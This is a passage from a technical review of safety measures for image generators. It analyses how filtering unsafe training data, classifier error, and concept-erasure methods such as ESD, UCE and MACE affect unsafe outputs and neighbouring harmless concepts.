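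Friedrich and colleagues describe the increase from 1.2% flagged images in the training data to 20.6% in the outputs as a 17-fold amplification. This comparison doesn't mean much, because nine in ten prompts were meant to elicit unsafe content. The model trained without flagged images still scored 16.6%, so including them added four percentage points.

They also conclude that the effect depends on the share of unsafe pictures in the dataset, not their number. Their main evidence is the second and last rows of the table, where the same 96,000 pictures had a much larger effect in a smaller dataset. But every model trained on 25.6 million views in total, so each unsafe picture appeared about 3 times in training with the large dataset and 26 times with the small one. To separate share from exposure, they trained another model with a 0.6% share for twice as long. Its rate was 18.8%, compared with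 18.4% at the original training length, while a model with a 1.2% share reached 20.0% after the same number of unsafe views. This supports their conclusion, but only weakly, because the gap is about one percentage point on 4,000 pictures per model.

If they are right, a filter that removes a fixed fraction of the unsafe pictures helps as much on 8 million pictures as on 1 million. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 200 to 600 pictures, because Verma and colleagues compared concepts within one dataset at a time, where a concept with more pictures also makes up a larger share of the dataset.

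The effect also varied by type of content. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures, but raising the unsafe share of the training data from 0% to 9.6% increased weapons in the outputs by only 0.8 points. Nudity rose by 2.4 points and violence by 2.1. Hate and self-harm showed no clear trend across the seven models. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, while hate depends more on context. For concepts that depend on context, removing pictures may do little even if the filter recognises them.

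### What remains at zero

Unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard missed when it cleaned the data could explain the 16.6%. Friedrich and colleagues therefore built a stricter dataset, keeping only pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. They also trained on real web pictures, in case the problem came from generated ones.

| Which pictures the researchers kept | Number | Outputs LlavaGuard judged unsafe |
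|---|---|---|
| Safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Safe according to all four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Safe according to LlavaGuard, smaller set | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| Safe according to all four, smaller set | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| Real pictures, safe according to LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

In the first dataset, only 1.0% of the pictures were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers, which the paper calls far too little to explain the remaining unsafe outputs. Yet its results show that a 1.2% unsafe share adds four points, so missed pictures could well account for the drop from 16.6% to 13.6%. They don't explain the remaining 13.6% well, unless all four classifiers missed the same pictures.

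The drop could also be chance. When the researchers trained the 0% model five times with different random seeds, its average rate ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. (In the published grid of results for these runs, the first row and first column are identical, and the same is true of the grid for the 1.2% model. This looks like a copying error, so the exact range is uncertain.)

The higher rate for real pictures shows that the remainder isn't peculiar to generated training data. The gap between the two rates is harder to interpret, because the developers of FLUX and Midjourney may already have kept some content out of their generators' output, and a model trained on photographs may produce more realistic pictures, which a judge might flag more readily.

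Another possible source is the text encoder. The researchers used a pretrained encoder and did not train it further, so their filter had no effect on what it had learned. They repeated the training with two other encoders. One was SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe meanings.

| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, 0% training share | Unsafe outputs, 1.2% training share |
|---|---|---|
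| T5-Gemma (the default) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Switching the encoder to SafeCLIP made a bigger difference than removing the 1.2% of training data. Even when trained on the uncleaned data, the model with SafeCLIP did better than the model with the default encoder trained on the cleaned data.

Friedrich and colleagues then looked for a single "unsafe" direction in T5-Gemma's embeddings by averaging the difference between 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts. Removing this direction didn't lower the rate (16.8%, compared with 15.6% before). They infer that most of the remainder comes from the image-generating network, which can assemble unsafe pictures from safe parts. That fits the work on composition, but they reached it by elimination, and their test of the encoder was narrow because it removed only one direction, while unsafe meaning could be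 spread over many.

### How much of the remainder is classifier error

The four classifiers flagged very different shares of the 0% model's pictures: 9.2% for both LlamaGuard-3 and the Stable Diffusion checker, 16.6% for LlavaGuard and 19.3% for ShieldGemma-2. This is partly because their policies differ, since the Stable Diffusion checker covers only sex and nudity. But LlavaGuard put just 5.1% of the pictures in its two categories for sex and nudity, compared with the checker's 9.2%, so at least one of these two classifiers is probably making a lot of mistakes.

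Poor image quality also seems to trigger LlavaGuard. It flagged 34% and 29% of the images from two 0% models as unsafe when the models were a quarter of the way through training, about twice the rate at the end. A model is unlikely to be better at drawing violence that early than when it is finished, so the higher rate may come from mangled bodies that look like injuries.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If $t$ is the true unsafe share, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ the share of safe pictures it wrongly flags, then the share it flags is $o = tr + (1-t)f$, which gives

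$$t = \frac{o - f}{r - f}$$

LlavaGuard's recall was 83% in the test by Panchal and colleagues, which covered only sexual content. With that figure and the 13.6% from the strictest dataset, the true share would be:

| Safe pictures wrongly flagged | True unsafe share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% |
| 5% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 4.9% |
| 13.6% | 0% |

LlavaGuard flagged about 1% of pictures from harmless prompts, so its false positive rate there can't be much higher. Its false positive rate on pictures from the other prompts, which are more often borderline, is unknown. The rate works out to about 24% in Panchal and colleagues' test, where many of the safe pictures were probably borderline. Friedrich and colleagues report no human labels for the generated pictures, so the 13.6% could be mostly real or mostly error. A few hundred human labels would narrow this down a lot.

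The comparison between models is more reliable. If the classifier's error rates are the same for every model, the difference between models in the share of pictures flagged is the true difference multiplied by $r - f$, which is less than 1. Classifier error would then make the effect of unsafe training data look smaller than it is.

The formula can't reveal what LlavaGuard fails to detect, because LlavaGuard both filtered the training data and scored the results. If it misses some kind of hateful symbol, the symbol stays in the training data, the generator may learn to draw it, and the score doesn't change. The other classifiers help only if they can detect the symbol.

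### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually fine-tune a generator after its main training to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. Unsafe outputs from the 0% model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, about the same as the model with a 5% unsafe share before fine-tuning. The other models also became less safe, and the gap between the 0% and 9.6% models narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9.

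Image quality could again have affected LlavaGuard's judgments. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with SafeCLIP, the original schedule of 20,000 steps produced visual artifacts that LlavaGuard flagged. After they cut the schedule to 1,000 steps, the rate still rose by 8.7 points with the default encoder and 9.4 with SafeCLIP. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a model more capable and realistic in general. If so, it improves how the model draws concepts it could already partly draw, and doesn't restore anything the filter removed.

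### What happens to harmless concepts

Filtering also removes acceptable pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports that filters for sexual and violent pictures removed about 5% of the image generator's training dataset, and that most of those pictures broke no rule. OpenAI had set the filters to catch as much as possible, reasoning that it's easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters also cut the number of captions containing the word "woman" by 14%, but those containing "man" by only 6%.

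OpenAI trained two GLIDE models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men. To explain the difference, OpenAI suggested that the dataset might show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and the filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real data, a classifier estimated how likely each picture was to come from the unfiltered set. A picture with a probability of 0.8 got a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. This brought the change in both "woman" and "man" to within 1%. However, reweighting can't bring back a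 kind of picture that is completely gone. It might also give extra weight to forbidden pictures that the filter missed, since these resemble the ones it removed. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company made its filters less selective for that model, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

The study of filtering out children found similar side effects on related concepts. Creţu and colleagues gave their models the one-word prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman", 50 times each, and asked people to rate the pictures. For models trained on LAION-Face, raters were 2.3 points less confident on a seven-point scale that the filtered model's playground pictures showed playgrounds. For models trained on CC3M, their confidence did not change significantly. This is probably because LAION-Face includes only pictures with a face, and the faces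 in playgrounds are mostly children's. More than half of the pictures in CC3M show no people, so plenty of empty playgrounds remained.

Raters judged mothers in the generated images to be 12.5 years older after filtering on CC3M and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face, presumably because young mothers often appear with their children. The filtered LAION-Face model also generated mothers and women more often as paintings or in other stylised forms.

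Some of this might come from the detector's many false positives, so Creţu and colleagues repeated the training with more precise detectors. On LAION-Face, mothers were no longer significantly older, but playgrounds were still worse. On CC3M, mothers were still much older, and playgrounds were now worse too. A more accurate filter therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it still removes pictures of mothers with their children.

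Overall quality scores can miss such changes. Friedrich and colleagues assessed quality with scores such as FID, which average over many kinds of pictures, and found no measurable loss from filtering. Creţu and colleagues used a similar score, which didn't change significantly in most of their comparisons. They expect larger datasets to make playgrounds easier to draw again, because more pictures remain after filtering, but they don't expect the extra pictures to correct the shift in how mothers look.

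## How fine-tuning removes a concept and how far the removal reaches

Concept erasure modifies a trained model to suppress a forbidden concept, so the developer doesn't have to filter the data and retrain. It often takes only minutes and may need little more than the concept's name. But all concepts share the same weights, so a change aimed at one also affects others. How far the change spreads determines what the erasure misses and what it damages.

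Three methods from 2023 cover the main approaches, and papers from 2026 still use them as comparisons.

### Steering away from a name

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned the negative prompt into a permanent change of the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. One training step goes like this:

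1. The model being tuned partly denoises an image for the forbidden prompt $c$, such as "Van Gogh".
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this half-finished image twice, once with $c$ and once with the empty prompt.
3. The program combines the two predictions into a target that points away from $c$, and adjusts the tuned model so that its own prediction for $c$ moves towards that target.

The loss is

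$$L = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing)\bigr)\bigr] \rVert^2$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen weights and $\eta$ for the strength of the push. If the frozen copy predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 for "Van Gogh", the target is 0.10 with $\eta = 1$ and -0.10 with $\eta = 3$. The training takes 1,000 steps with one image each.

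The forbidden concept enters this formula only through $c$, which is a single short text. The formula has no term for synonyms that should also be removed, or for related concepts that should be kept.

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, and mostly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u changes the rest of the denoising network and affects pictures regardless of the prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, pictures imitating other artists also lost some of their style. They wanted this wider effect for nudity. On 4,703 prompts, many of which don't mention nudity, NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 of the original model's pictures and 134 of the tuned model's.

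They also erased ten easily recognised kinds of object with ESD-u, one at a time. On average, a classifier's accuracy on pictures of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on the other nine fell too, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches survived best, at 54.2%, because the model tended to drop the crosses and keep the building. Stronger erasure did more damage elsewhere:

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on everyday objects |
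|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

### Redirecting a name to an anchor

ESD doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, have the developer choose an anchor concept. To replace Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous pet, with an ordinary cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 images from them, and swapped "cat" for "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Training then minimises the difference between two noise predictions for the same noisy image:

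$$L = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\bar\theta}(x_t, a) \rVert$$

Here $c$ is a prompt with the forbidden name and $a$ is the same prompt with the anchor. The bar means training treats the anchor's prediction as a fixed target. Because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", training could also change the model's output for "cat", so an additional loss on the anchor prompts keeps that output from drifting. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

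The forbidden list now has 200 prompts, but they all contain the same name. They differ in details such as whether the cat sleeps, sits on a sofa or wears a hat, so the model is trained on few other ways of describing the animal.

After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh from a diffusion model, it could still generate his *Starry Night* from the prompt "starry night painting" (under-erasure) and had become slightly worse at Monet (over-erasure). They removed the painting by adding its title as another target for erasure.

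For one task, stopping the model from reproducing particular training images, they extended the list from the start. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the captions and added the three paraphrases that most often produced the copied image. For eight such images, near-copies fell from 60.1% of the output to 0.3%, so a longer list clearly works for the prompts on it.

### Calculating the new weights

Other methods skip training and solve for the new weights directly. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced this approach with TIME, which changes assumptions such as "roses are red". *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) extended it to erasure with UCE.

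Both methods edit the two matrices that turn text embeddings into the keys and values of cross-attention. If $W$ is one of these matrices before the edit and $W'$ the same matrix afterwards, UCE minimises

$$\sum_{c \in E} \lVert W'c - v_c \rVert^2 + \sum_{p \in P} \lVert W'p - Wp \rVert^2$$

$E$ is the list of concepts to erase, and $v_c$ is the output that each should have after the edit. For a painter, this could be the original output for "art", and for nudity, it could be the output for the empty prompt. $P$ is a list of concepts to preserve. The minimum has an exact formula that takes less than a minute to compute.

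| Method | Forbidden texts in the formula | What the model draws instead | Harmless concepts in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | One text | Not specified | None |
| Concept Ablation | 200 prompts with one name | The anchor | The anchor |
| UCE | The list $E$ | The anchor or an unprompted picture | The list $P$ |

### The reach of a simple edit

TIME's formula is simple enough to show exactly what happens to concepts on neither list. Take one forbidden concept with embedding $c$, scaled to length 1, and one desired output $v$. The edit minimises

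$$\lVert W'c - v \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert^2$$

The first term moves the output for $c$ to $v$, and the second keeps the weights close to their old values. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W'$ is zero:

$$(W'c - v)\,c^T + \lambda(W' - W) = 0$$

The change $W' - W$ must therefore have the form $u\,c^T$ for some vector $u$. Putting this back into the equation, and using $c \cdot c = 1$, gives $u + Wc - v + \lambda u = 0$, so $u = (v - Wc)/(1+\lambda)$. For the embedding $x$ of any other text, the output after the edit is

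$$W'x = Wx + \frac{(c \cdot x)\,(v - Wc)}{1 + \lambda}$$

If $x$ also has length 1, $c \cdot x$ is its cosine similarity to the forbidden concept. Every text receives the same change, scaled by that similarity. Suppose a developer erases "cat", with invented similarities for three other texts:

| Text | Should it go? | Similarity to "cat" | Share of the change, $\lambda$ near 0 | Share of the change, $\lambda = 1$ |
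|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | Yes | 1.0 | 100% | 50% |
| "kitty" | Yes | 0.9 | 90% | 45% |
| "the pet that purrs and hunts mice" | Yes | 0.4 | 40% | 20% |
| "dog" | No | 0.7 | 70% | 35% |

The description receives too little of the change and the dog receives too much. Adjusting $\lambda$ can't correct both errors because it scales every row equally. Making the change 2.5 times as strong would give the description 100%, but it would give the dog 175%. The crayon pistol and the hairdryer also couldn't both be treated correctly with a single setting.

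A preserve list helps the concepts on it. Suppose the developer requires that the output for "dog", with embedding $d$, stay exactly the same, and keeps $\lambda$ near 0. The factor $c \cdot x$ in the formula then becomes

$$\frac{c \cdot x - 0.7\,(d \cdot x)}{1 - 0.7^2}$$

which is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", as intended. But take a fox with a similarity of 0.6 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog". Its share of the change rises from 60% to 76%. The edit now concentrates on whatever distinguishes cats from dogs, and in this example the fox has plenty of it. Protecting one neighbour can therefore make things worse for another that nobody listed.

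Erasing a concept by projection has the same reach. Setting $v$ and $\lambda$ to zero gives $W' = W(I - cc^T)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This removes the part of each embedding that lies in the concept's direction. Chen and colleagues use a similar projection but widen the single direction into a subspace. They estimate the subspace partly from a reference image, because words may not capture a style. A wider subspace covers more descriptions of the concept but also overlaps with more neighbouring concepts.

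### Where the linear picture stops holding

The formula gives the change in one layer's keys or values. A 40% change there doesn't mean that cats disappear from 40% of the pictures, because the keys pass through a softmax and the picture develops over many steps. A small change may have no visible effect or may change the result completely. Chen and colleagues show that Van Gogh's style survives earlier erasure methods when the prompt says "Vincent Gogh". Either the text encoder places this name further from "Van Gogh" than the spelling suggests, or what remains of the original output is enough to produce his style.

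UCE edits the output for the embedding of a name's last token, but in real prompts that embedding changes with the words before it, and the embeddings of later words also carry some information about the cat.

Fine-tuning with many small steps follows a similar rule only at the start. For a model with a single output $f$, one step of size $\alpha$ on the squared error for $c$ changes the output for $x$ by about

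$$-2\alpha\,e\,(g_x \cdot g_c)$$

where $e$ is the error on $c$, and $g_x$ and $g_c$ list how strongly each weight affects the two outputs. In a single linear layer, $g_x \cdot g_c$ is just $x \cdot c$, so the rule matches the derivation. In a deep network it also depends on the noisy image, the denoising step and the current weights. It changes as training proceeds, and after 1,000 steps a developer can no longer read the reach off the text embeddings.

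ESD-u departs furthest from the formula because the layers it changes don't receive the prompt directly. In those layers, similarity between partly denoised images matters more than similarity between texts. This is why ESD-u can remove nudity from images whose prompts never mention it. It may also be why erasing French horns or garbage trucks cut accuracy on the other nine object classes to about 50%.

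Fine-tuning on the same forbidden prompts can remove more or less depending on the training pictures. Kumari and colleagues normally train on noisy pictures of the anchor. When they used pictures of the forbidden concept instead, the model also lost famous paintings that the normal version could still produce from their titles. The change worked slightly better for styles but worse for characters and other specific objects.

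### How erasure spreads in tests

For the formula to cause trouble in practice, harmless neighbours must sometimes be closer to a concept than its own variants are. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, measured distances between CLIP embeddings and found exactly this. The distance from "dog" to "cat" is 0.419, and from "dog" to "guide dog" it is 0.539. If the embeddings have length 1, as is usual when people compare them, a distance $D$ corresponds to a cosine similarity of $1 - D^2/2$:

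| Compared with "dog" | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.419 | 0.91 |
| pig | 0.466 | 0.89 |
| service dog | 0.533 | 0.86 |
| guide dog | 0.539 | 0.85 |

With these similarities, an edit that erases "dog" would change the cat and the pig more than the guide dog. (The figures are only a guide to what a real edit would do, since it acts on the embeddings of individual tokens.)

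Xue and colleagues then tested whether erasure removes what it should. For each concept, they had a language model list 15 other expressions, such as synonyms and subtypes, and 15 harmless neighbours. They set aside some of each for testing. The scores below are accuracies for 20 kinds of object. After erasure, the first two columns should be low and the last should be high.

| Method | The erased name | Other expressions for it | Harmless neighbours |
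|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| ESD-x | 3.3% | 39.9% | 69.9% |
| UCE | 1.3% | 8.4% | 14.6% |
| RealEra | 48.9% | 72.6% | 77.2% |
| MACE | 2.1% | 9.1% | 68.8% |
| CRCE | 1.3% | 26.3% | 79.6% |

ESD-x nearly always removed the name, but the object often came back under another expression, and neighbouring concepts were damaged too. UCE removed the other expressions, but also most of the neighbours. The formula seems to explain this loss of close concepts, especially since distant ones survived the object test in the UCE paper. Gandikota and colleagues erased objects as different as a French horn and a fish, one at a time and without a preserve list, and accuracy on the others stayed at about 80%.

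When Xue and colleagues used UCE to erase cartoon characters and similar figures, the edited model scored only 1% on harmless neighbouring concepts. Such a low score suggests that the edit damaged the model in general, so their UCE results may exaggerate how far a single edit spreads.

RealEra tries to extend the removal's reach by also erasing random points in a sphere around the concept's embedding. It did poorly on objects, as the embedding distances for "dog" would suggest, because a sphere around "dog" wide enough to contain "guide dog" also contains "cat".

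MACE fits the formula least well. It removed other expressions of the concept about as thoroughly as UCE and kept most of the neighbouring concepts. It also uses information from the image, since it weakens the link between the concept's words and the image regions where the concept appears. One number from the text embeddings therefore doesn't fully determine the effects of a more elaborate method. MACE was much less selective with celebrities, where accuracy on people it should have kept fell from 93.2% to 30.4%.

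*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reports how far the erasure of Snoopy changed pictures of other things. The scores are FIDs, so higher means a bigger change:

| Method | Mickey | Spongebob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 38.4 | 41.6 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| MACE | 118.0 | 111.9 | 82.0 | 43.3 | 66.0 |
| AdaVD | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| CARE | 4.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

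Erasing Snoopy affected images of other cartoon characters more than images of dogs, even though Snoopy is a dog. The paper attributes this to the direction for "Snoopy" including shapes and textures that many characters share. This is plausible, but FID also depends on how varied the images of each subject are, and Concept Ablation uses "dog" as the anchor for Snoopy, which its training protects.

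AdaVD and CARE disturb other concepts far less. They leave the weights alone and subtract the concept's direction from the cross-attention values during generation. Before subtracting, they multiply the change by a gate:

$$\delta(x) = \frac{s}{1 + e^{-p(x - b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the similarity to the concept, $s$ sets the maximum strength, and the gate opens around the threshold $b$. With $s = 1$, $p = 50$ and a threshold of 0.8, the gate would let through 99% of the change for "kitty" at 0.9 but less than 1% for "dog" at 0.7. The indirect description at 0.4 also gets almost none of the change, so the gate reduces over-erasure but leaves more under-erasure.

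CARE, the method proposed in that paper, also adjusts the erased direction by removing what the concept shares with a small set of protected concepts. This can weaken the erasure. When Snoopy and Mickey were erased together, Mickey's similarity score was 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD. A lower score means better erasure.

### Erasing a hundred concepts

One reply to all this is to make the list longer. If "Starry Night" survives, add it, and if Monet suffers, put him on the preserve list. Nothing in UCE's formula limits either list to a few entries. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them in a single edit and preserved the rest. They then tested the model on captions of everyday scenes:

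| Artists erased | Artists preserved | Match between picture and caption (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Removing 100 artists from the model did little damage, but removing 500 ruined its output even for prompts unrelated to art. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model must retain a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities.

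The last row may have a simpler cause. Suppose all 1,000 artists share the anchor "art", whose output is $v$, and the preserve list is empty. If the artists' embeddings point in enough different directions, the best solution is a matrix of the form $W' = v\,w^T$ for some vector $w$. For any text $x$, the output is then $(w \cdot x)\,v$, a multiple of the output for "art", so the outputs for "fox" and "teapot" would differ only by a scalar factor.

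Other methods can also remove many concepts. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says that MACE erases up to 100 concepts by training a separate adapter (a small add-on to the weights) for each one and merging the adapters with an exact formula. It adds that this takes a lot of computation and that MACE doesn't work for models that build images piece by piece. Kim and Qi mention another method, EMCID, that can make more than 1,000 edits at once.

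*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports erasing 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds. They argue that adding a change to the weights disturbs the angles between the model's internal directions, so they instead rotate each layer's weights as a whole. In their test, halving the weights hardly affected pictures of a cat, but a small rotation changed what the model drew. The new objective still takes lists of concepts to erase, anchors, and concepts to keep.

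These methods assume that the developer knows the whole list in advance, whereas an administrator adds names over time. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, erased 100 celebrities one after another and tested the model on 100 others it was supposed to keep:

| Method | Erased celebrities still recognised | Other celebrities still recognised |
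|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0% | 70.6% |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% |
| CEASE (their method) | 3.5% | 65.9% |

They trace the damage to edits of the same form as the one derived above. Each edit slightly changes an unrelated prompt, in proportion to the prompt's similarity to some direction, and these changes add up. Suppose a prompt receives 10% of the full change from each of 100 edits. The total is ten times a full edit if all the changes point the same way, but only one full edit if they are at right angles to each other, because 100 perpendicular steps of 0.1 cover a distance of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$. Celebrities all have the same anchor, "a person", so their edits are likely to overlap in direction. CEASE therefore protects the anchor and, where it detects interference, turns new edits away from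 the directions of earlier ones.

An operator who has kept the original weights could avoid much of this by calculating one joint edit for the whole list whenever it changes, which takes only a few seconds for 100 concepts. This doesn't help with the collapse at 500 artists, because that happened in a joint edit.

### Grouping concepts under a parent

*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to group the concepts to be erased under parent classes. Jays, macaws and bald eagles go under "bird", for example, and all celebrities go under "person". The method then trains one adapter for each parent class, whereas MACE trains one for each concept.

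During fine-tuning, a separate model marks the region of the picture where the forbidden concept appears, and the loss penalises attention from the concept's words to that region. Ordinary diffusion training on the rest of the picture preserves the model's ability to generate images.

Erasing many members of a class tends to damage the class itself. Tu and colleagues show pictures of ordinary people deteriorating as the number of erased celebrities grows. They prevent this through the structure of the adapter, which turns the layer's output for an embedding $h$ into

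$$Wh + ABh$$

The method trains only $A$ and fixes the matrix $B$ in advance so that it maps the directions representing the parent class to zero. If an embedding $b$ lies entirely in those directions, $Bb = 0$ and the adapter adds nothing, whatever training does to $A$. Training can therefore change the output for "macaw" without changing the output for its parent class, "bird".

The hierarchy in Tu and colleagues' method doesn't solve the problem of unseen members, because the method erases only the concepts the developer lists. It uses the parent class, such as "bird", to share adapters and prevent damage, and it deliberately protects that class. The model should therefore still be able to generate a heron if herons aren't on the list, and if it can't, the erasure has gone too far.

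An administrator who wants to forbid every bird could enter "bird" as the forbidden concept. Whether this also removes herons would depend on how the model represents them relative to "bird", just as erasing "dog" may or may not remove the guide dog. Grouping also reduces the number of adapters only when the concepts share a useful parent. Vapes, one politician and a floral pattern have no such parent, so they would still need three adapters.

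### Why a long list is still a list

Long lists do extend the reach to some concepts that aren't on them. For $n$ forbidden concepts whose embeddings are at right angles to each other, and $\lambda$ near 0, the simple edit becomes

$$W'x = Wx + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i \cdot x)\,(v_i - Wc_i)$$

Suppose a vape has a similarity of 0.4 to each of four listed smoking products, which are at right angles to one another. One entry covers 40% of the length of the vape's embedding, and all four together cover $\sqrt{4 \times 0.4^2} = 80\%$. Real smoking products resemble each other, so extra entries add less than this, but the vape is still better covered than with one entry. A sacred object at right angles to every entry is unchanged, however many smoking products are listed.

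CRCE adds two lists to ESD, so comparing the two methods shows how much the lists help with both listed and unlisted expressions. Its loss has terms that erase other expressions for the concept and terms that preserve harmless neighbours, each weighted by the language model's confidence that the entry belongs there. For objects, accuracy on the expressions used in training was 12.8%, compared with 37.7% for ESD-x, a drop of about two thirds. On expressions not used in training, it was 26.3%, compared with 39.9%, a drop of about one third. The list therefore also helped with wordings it didn't include, but roughly half as much.

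The same language model generated the listed and unlisted expressions in this test, and they were split at random, so the unlisted ones are about as similar to the list as unseen wordings can be. The test also showed no such gap for celebrities, but the original model recognised them from indirect descriptions only 18% of the time, so there was little to erase.

Preserve lists have the same limitation. Wu and colleagues point out that a finite set of retained concepts guarantees nothing for prompts outside the combinations it covers. A developer therefore has to choose both which concepts to remove and which to preserve, and how much the model's response to any other text changes depends on how similar that text is to the listed concepts. For example, if the developer protected dogs but didn't think of foxes, a user who asks for a fox may get a damaged picture.

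## How the choice of tuning data biases the result

Ni and colleagues argued that a fine-tuned model inherits the biases of its tuning data. Several papers compare different tuning data using roughly the same model and training method, usually to promote a better way of choosing the data. The developer can introduce bias through four choices: the prompts that represent the forbidden concept, the anchor that replaces it, the harmless concepts that training protects, and the classifier or person that labels examples as unsafe.

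### One keyword or twenty prompts

Most erasure methods represent a concept by its name. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the name with prompts that put the target in different situations, a method they called Diversified Unlearning. An ordinary method teaches the model to treat "a photo of Henry Cavill" as "a photo of a man". Diversified Unlearning also teaches it to treat "Henry Cavill waving" as "a man waving". The researchers used a language model to generate the situations and kept only prompts that reliably produced the target.

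They did this for ESD, UCE and the newer methods AP, AGE and ACE, with 20 prompts per concept (5 for UCE). UCE needed a special version because it works only on text embeddings. The embedding of "Henry Cavill waving" also represents waving, so erasing all of it would make the model worse at generating anyone waving. They therefore changed only the embeddings of the name, mixing in 0.1% of the embeddings of phrases such as "an actor".

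The first two result columns below come from a test that erased ten celebrities at once. A vision-language model scored how much each picture resembled the real person, from 0 to 100. The last column comes from a separate test that erased nudity. It shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet found in pictures from 4,703 prompts, compared with 743 for the original model. Each cell shows the result with one keyword, then with varied prompts.

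| Method | Erased celebrities (lower is better) | Other celebrities (higher is better) | Exposed body parts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 → 5.5 | 31.7 → 46.2 | 377 → 212 |
| UCE | 4.5 → 2.8 | 31.4 → 24.4 | 253 → 196 |
| AP | 13.6 → 6.1 | 15.0 → 51.2 | 355 → 172 |
| AGE | 18.8 → 12.6 | 7.0 → 12.6 | 300 → 244 |
| ACE | 29.5 → 13.5 | 76.7 → 75.1 | 39 → 49 |

All five methods removed the celebrities better with varied prompts than with a single keyword. The effect on other celebrities was mixed, with AP preserving them far better and UCE preserving them worse. (AGE's score is 12.59 for both erased and other celebrities, which may be a copying error.) However, UCE and ACE did slightly worse with varied prompts when erasing the video game character Mario.

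All these prompts name the target, so they vary what Henry Cavill is doing but not how the user refers to him. Results for Mario suggest that varied prompts help less when the user doesn't name the target. On the main test, they lowered AP's resemblance score from 12.7 to 8.6, or about a third. On prompts that leave out Mario's name but can still produce him, the score fell only from 38.1 to 33.8, or about a tenth.

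### Concepts too broad for one description

A name identifies a person fairly well, but "violence" covers bloodshed, gunfights and riots. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, show examples in which earlier methods removed the blood but left the gunfights and riots. They represent a broad concept with 16 "prototypes":

1. They write 400 prompts that contain the concept, and a twin of each without it. In one pair, "artistic nude silhouette" becomes "casual clothing".
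2. The generator makes four pictures from each prompt, with the same random seeds for both twins.
3. CLIP embeds the pictures, and the program subtracts the embeddings of the harmless pictures from those of the forbidden ones. The differences should mostly represent the concept.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the differences into 16 groups and averages each group.
5. For each average, the program searches for a sequence of token embeddings that CLIP places close to it. This sequence is the prototype, and it works like a prompt although it doesn't spell out any words.

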